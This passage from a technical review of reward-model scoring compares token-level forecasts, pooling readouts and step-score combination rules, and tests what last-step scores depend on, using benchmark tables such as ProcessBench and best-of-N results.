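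On Llama, using the smoothness and lookahead terms together gave a halfway accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 77.9% for the lookahead term alone and 61.1% for the smoothness term alone. Too much weight on these terms lowers accuracy, which fell to 72.8% at the last token when the lookahead weight was raised to 1 without the smoothness term.

The earlier Fibonacci example, in which the score dropped at a wrong number and then partly recovered, came from a model trained with this loss. When the answer gave ten correct numbers and then an unrequested eleventh, the score fell as the list went past ten. On the algebra problem, the score stayed level through two correct steps and dropped at the tokens that introduced y = 2.

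These scores forecast the reward of the finished response and don't measure the quality of the text so far. A weak opening can score well if most responses that begin that way end well. High scores tended to rise further by the end and low ones tended to fall further, so the early forecasts were too moderate. The score also often jumped at the end-of-sequence token, which makes sense because until then the response could still add a mistake or a missing fact.

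A forecast of this kind is useful in PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that normally trains a separate value model. Using one frozen reward model as both the reward model and the value model cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar validation rewards.

### Averaging the scores of a last-token model

The near-chance accuracy halfway through a response suggests that changing the readout after training is risky. For example, a developer could apply a standard reward model's head at every token and average the scores. With a linear head, this is the same calculation as mean pooling, but the training loss never used the scores from before the last token.

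The scores at individual tokens are also very noisy. In the standard Llama model, the squared difference between neighboring scores averaged 9.18, equivalent to a jump of about three points from one token to the next. The new loss cut this average to 0.06.

As a rough calculation, suppose two responses have 200 tokens each, and the better one scores 2 points higher at the last token. Suppose also that the scores at all other tokens are independent noise, with a standard deviation of 2.1 to match the jumps. Averaging reduces the two-point gap to 0.01, while the noise in the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 0.21. The better response would get the higher average only about 52% of the time.

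Real token scores aren't independent, and the two largest standard models did better than chance halfway through, so their averages might be more useful than this. Nikulkov did not test averaging. The results also come from one particular head. The middle hidden states may contain evidence that this head doesn't use but that a new head trained on their average might. The results don't directly apply to a reward model trained with mean pooling from the start, because its loss depends on every token.

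Even when the scores are temporally coherent, the last one is the natural choice for the reward, because the earlier scores are forecasts of it based on less of the response.

### Finding the flawed step

Scores that drop at a mistake can serve as a process reward model without step labels. Nikulkov tested this on *ProcessBench*, where the task is to find the earliest flawed step or determine that there is none. The method compares the scores at the ends of successive steps and flags a step when the change passes a threshold.

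The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a model can't score well by approving everything. A model that is right on 90% of the flawless solutions but only 30% of the flawed ones gets 45, well below the plain average of 60.

| Model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporally coherent, Llama-3.1-8B | General preferences | 23.7 |
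| Temporally coherent, Llama-3.1-8B | Final answers in mathematics | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, Llama-3.1-8B | Final answers in mathematics | 43.2 |
| RLHFlow, Llama-3.1-8B | Steps, estimated from final answers | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Steps, judged by people | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |

The temporally coherent model scored 44.9, slightly better than ImplicitPRM, which scored 43.2 and gets its token rewards from a DPO-style objective. The best model with step labels scored much higher, at 78.3. That model is nine times as large, but size explains little of the gap, since its 7-billion-parameter relative scored 73.5. The step labels may not explain all of the remaining gap either, because the Qwen models also started from a base specialized in mathematics.

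Step labels don't guarantee a good result. The RLHFlow model roughly follows a method that labels a step by how often solutions continuing from it reach the right answer. It scored well below the temporally coherent model, which used only final answers. One weakness of such labels is that a flawed step looks good if the right answer is still easy to reach from it.

The temporally coherent model also did much worse on the harder problems, scoring 68.9 on GSM8K and 28.3 on Omni-MATH. Flawed solutions reach right answers more often on Omni-MATH, so outcome labels are weaker evidence of whether the steps are correct. But the problems are also harder to judge, and the scores of models trained on step labels fell too, though by less.

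### Pooling within a step

A process reward model also needs a readout, because each step has many tokens. It can read the last token or pool over all of the step's tokens.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* compares these options for finding the step where an AI agent's failure began. A frozen language model reads the record of a failed task, and the method turns each step into one vector. It then looks for steps whose vectors have unusually small components along certain directions that are common among other steps. The table gives the percentage of failures for which the method picked the right step.

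| Test set | Qwen3.5-9B, mean | Qwen3.5-9B, last token | DeepSeek-8B, mean | DeepSeek-8B, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated by algorithm | 39.15 | 29.10 | 38.62 | 29.10 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 33.33 | 22.99 | 28.74 | 22.99 |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 33.33 | 24.03 | 40.31 | 24.81 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 21.01 | 21.01 | 29.71 | 24.64 |

The mean did better in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The test sets are small, with 63 failures in each of the three random splits used for the 39.15 result. The comparison may also favor the mean, because the ablations keep the layer, directions and other settings that worked best for the main method, which uses the mean. The last token might do better with different settings.

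The study also describes how any search for the worst step can go wrong, because the steps after an agent's mistake build on it and can look worse than the mistake itself. When a step looks suspicious, the method therefore passes suspicion back to the earlier steps it attends to. This raised accuracy on the first test set from 39.15% to 47.62% with the mean, but only from 29.10% to 29.63% with the last token. A single reward for the whole response doesn't need to separate a mistake from its consequences, since both should lower it.

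Lu and colleagues argue that a plain average over a step has a bias toward its beginning. They treat each hidden state as a running total, in which token j adds a contribution u_j to everything before it:

h_j = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_j

The first token's contribution is then part of every hidden state in the step, while the last token's is part of only one. Averaging over L tokens gives contribution u_k a weight of

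1 − (k − 1)/L

Averaging over a 20-token step gives the first contribution a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 0.05, so a false number at the end of the step barely changes the average. Reading only the last token would give every contribution a weight of 1.

The derivation assumes that each contribution stays intact in all later hidden states. A real transformer can change or discard it, so the bias may be weaker than the formula suggests. The proposed remedy gives later tokens more weight, but the last token gets only 2.7 times as much as the first. In a 20-token step, the last token gets 7.9% of the weight and the first gets 2.9%.

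On Llama-3.1-8B, this weighting detected flawed steps with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.862 for max pooling and 0.855 for the step's last token alone. Averaging over all tokens since the start of the reasoning gave 0.823, but that average includes earlier steps, so it isn't a fair test of averaging within one step. Since the weighting is fairly close to a plain average, its advantage over the last token agrees with the agent study's finding that, in a frozen model, tokens other than the last add useful evidence about a step.

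### Combining step scores

Once every step has a score, the reward model can combine the scores instead of pooling hidden states over the whole response. Three common rules are to take the lowest score, multiply the scores, or keep only the last one. The table applies these rules to invented scores for five-step solutions, where each score is the estimated probability that the step is sound.

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last | Average |
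|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sound steps, wrong conclusion | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Flawed third step, right answer | 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Error in third step, then corrected | 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Taking the minimum or the product of the step scores penalizes a flawed step heavily wherever it occurs, while using only the last score penalizes it only if it is in the conclusion. None of these rules can distinguish a correct answer reached by luck from one reached by correcting an error, because the step scores are the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a later step's score would have to reflect whether the earlier error still matters.

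If each score is the probability that a step is sound given that all earlier steps were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is sound. The product also tends to be lower for longer solutions. With every step at 0.95, it is 0.77 for five steps and 0.36 for 20. Taking the twentieth root of the 20-step product would remove this penalty but bring back dilution, because changing one step's score to 0.10 would lower the result only from 0.95 to 0.85.

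The minimum doesn't multiply small doubts together, but like the lowest token score, it can penalize good solutions for being long.

The right rule also depends on what the scores predict. The token-level verifier of Cobbe and colleagues estimates whether the final answer will be right, so each score already takes the earlier steps into account. The last score suits this verifier best because it uses the most information and can rise again after a correction. Multiplying the scores would count the same doubt repeatedly, so five scores of 0.9 that all reflect the same 10% chance of failure would give 0.59.

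### What a last-step score responds to

Keeping only the last step's score works if that score reflects the question and all the earlier steps. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by changing the input to four reward models and using their scores for best-of-N sampling. The two Skywork reward models chose among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the two Llama reward models chose among eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems.

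| Input to the reward model | Skywork, 1.5B | Skywork, 7B | Llama, outcome labels | Llama, step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, one attempt | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and whole solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Question removed | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6% | 65.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
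| Question swapped for another | 65.4% | 64.5% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

(Two of the averages published for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, for the second half removed and the question swapped, don't match the scores on the four problem sets. The table uses recalculated values.)

Removing the question had little effect on the Skywork models. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is internally consistent more than whether it solves the problem. But solutions often restate the important facts from the question, so a reward model may work out much of the problem without seeing the question. The conclusion also fits the Llama models less well, since they lost between a fifth and a third of their gain over a single attempt when the question was removed.

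Swapping the question is a better test, and it suggests the opposite. With the wrong question, both Llama models did slightly worse than no selection at all, so they clearly use the question when they have one. Changing only the numbers in the question also altered the scores, most strongly on GSM8K, which suggests that the models compare those numbers with the ones in the solution.

Every model kept at least half of its gain when the first half of a solution's steps was removed, so the later steps hold much of the evidence needed for a last-step score. The Llama model with outcome labels also kept about three quarters of its gain when given only the first half. This seems to conflict with the results for Nikulkov's standard models, whose halfway scores were near chance. One possible reason is that the solutions here were cut at the end of a step, where a score is more likely to be meaningful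 than in the middle of a sentence. The models were also trained differently, these on right and wrong solutions and Nikulkov's on general preferences.

Cutting solutions down to the final answer changed the scores more than any other cut, so these reward models' scores depend on more than the answer. It is still unclear whether one bad step in an otherwise convincing solution would affect the score, because every change to the solutions removed many steps at once. A more direct test would alter a single step, keep the right answer, and compare the score with the original solution's.
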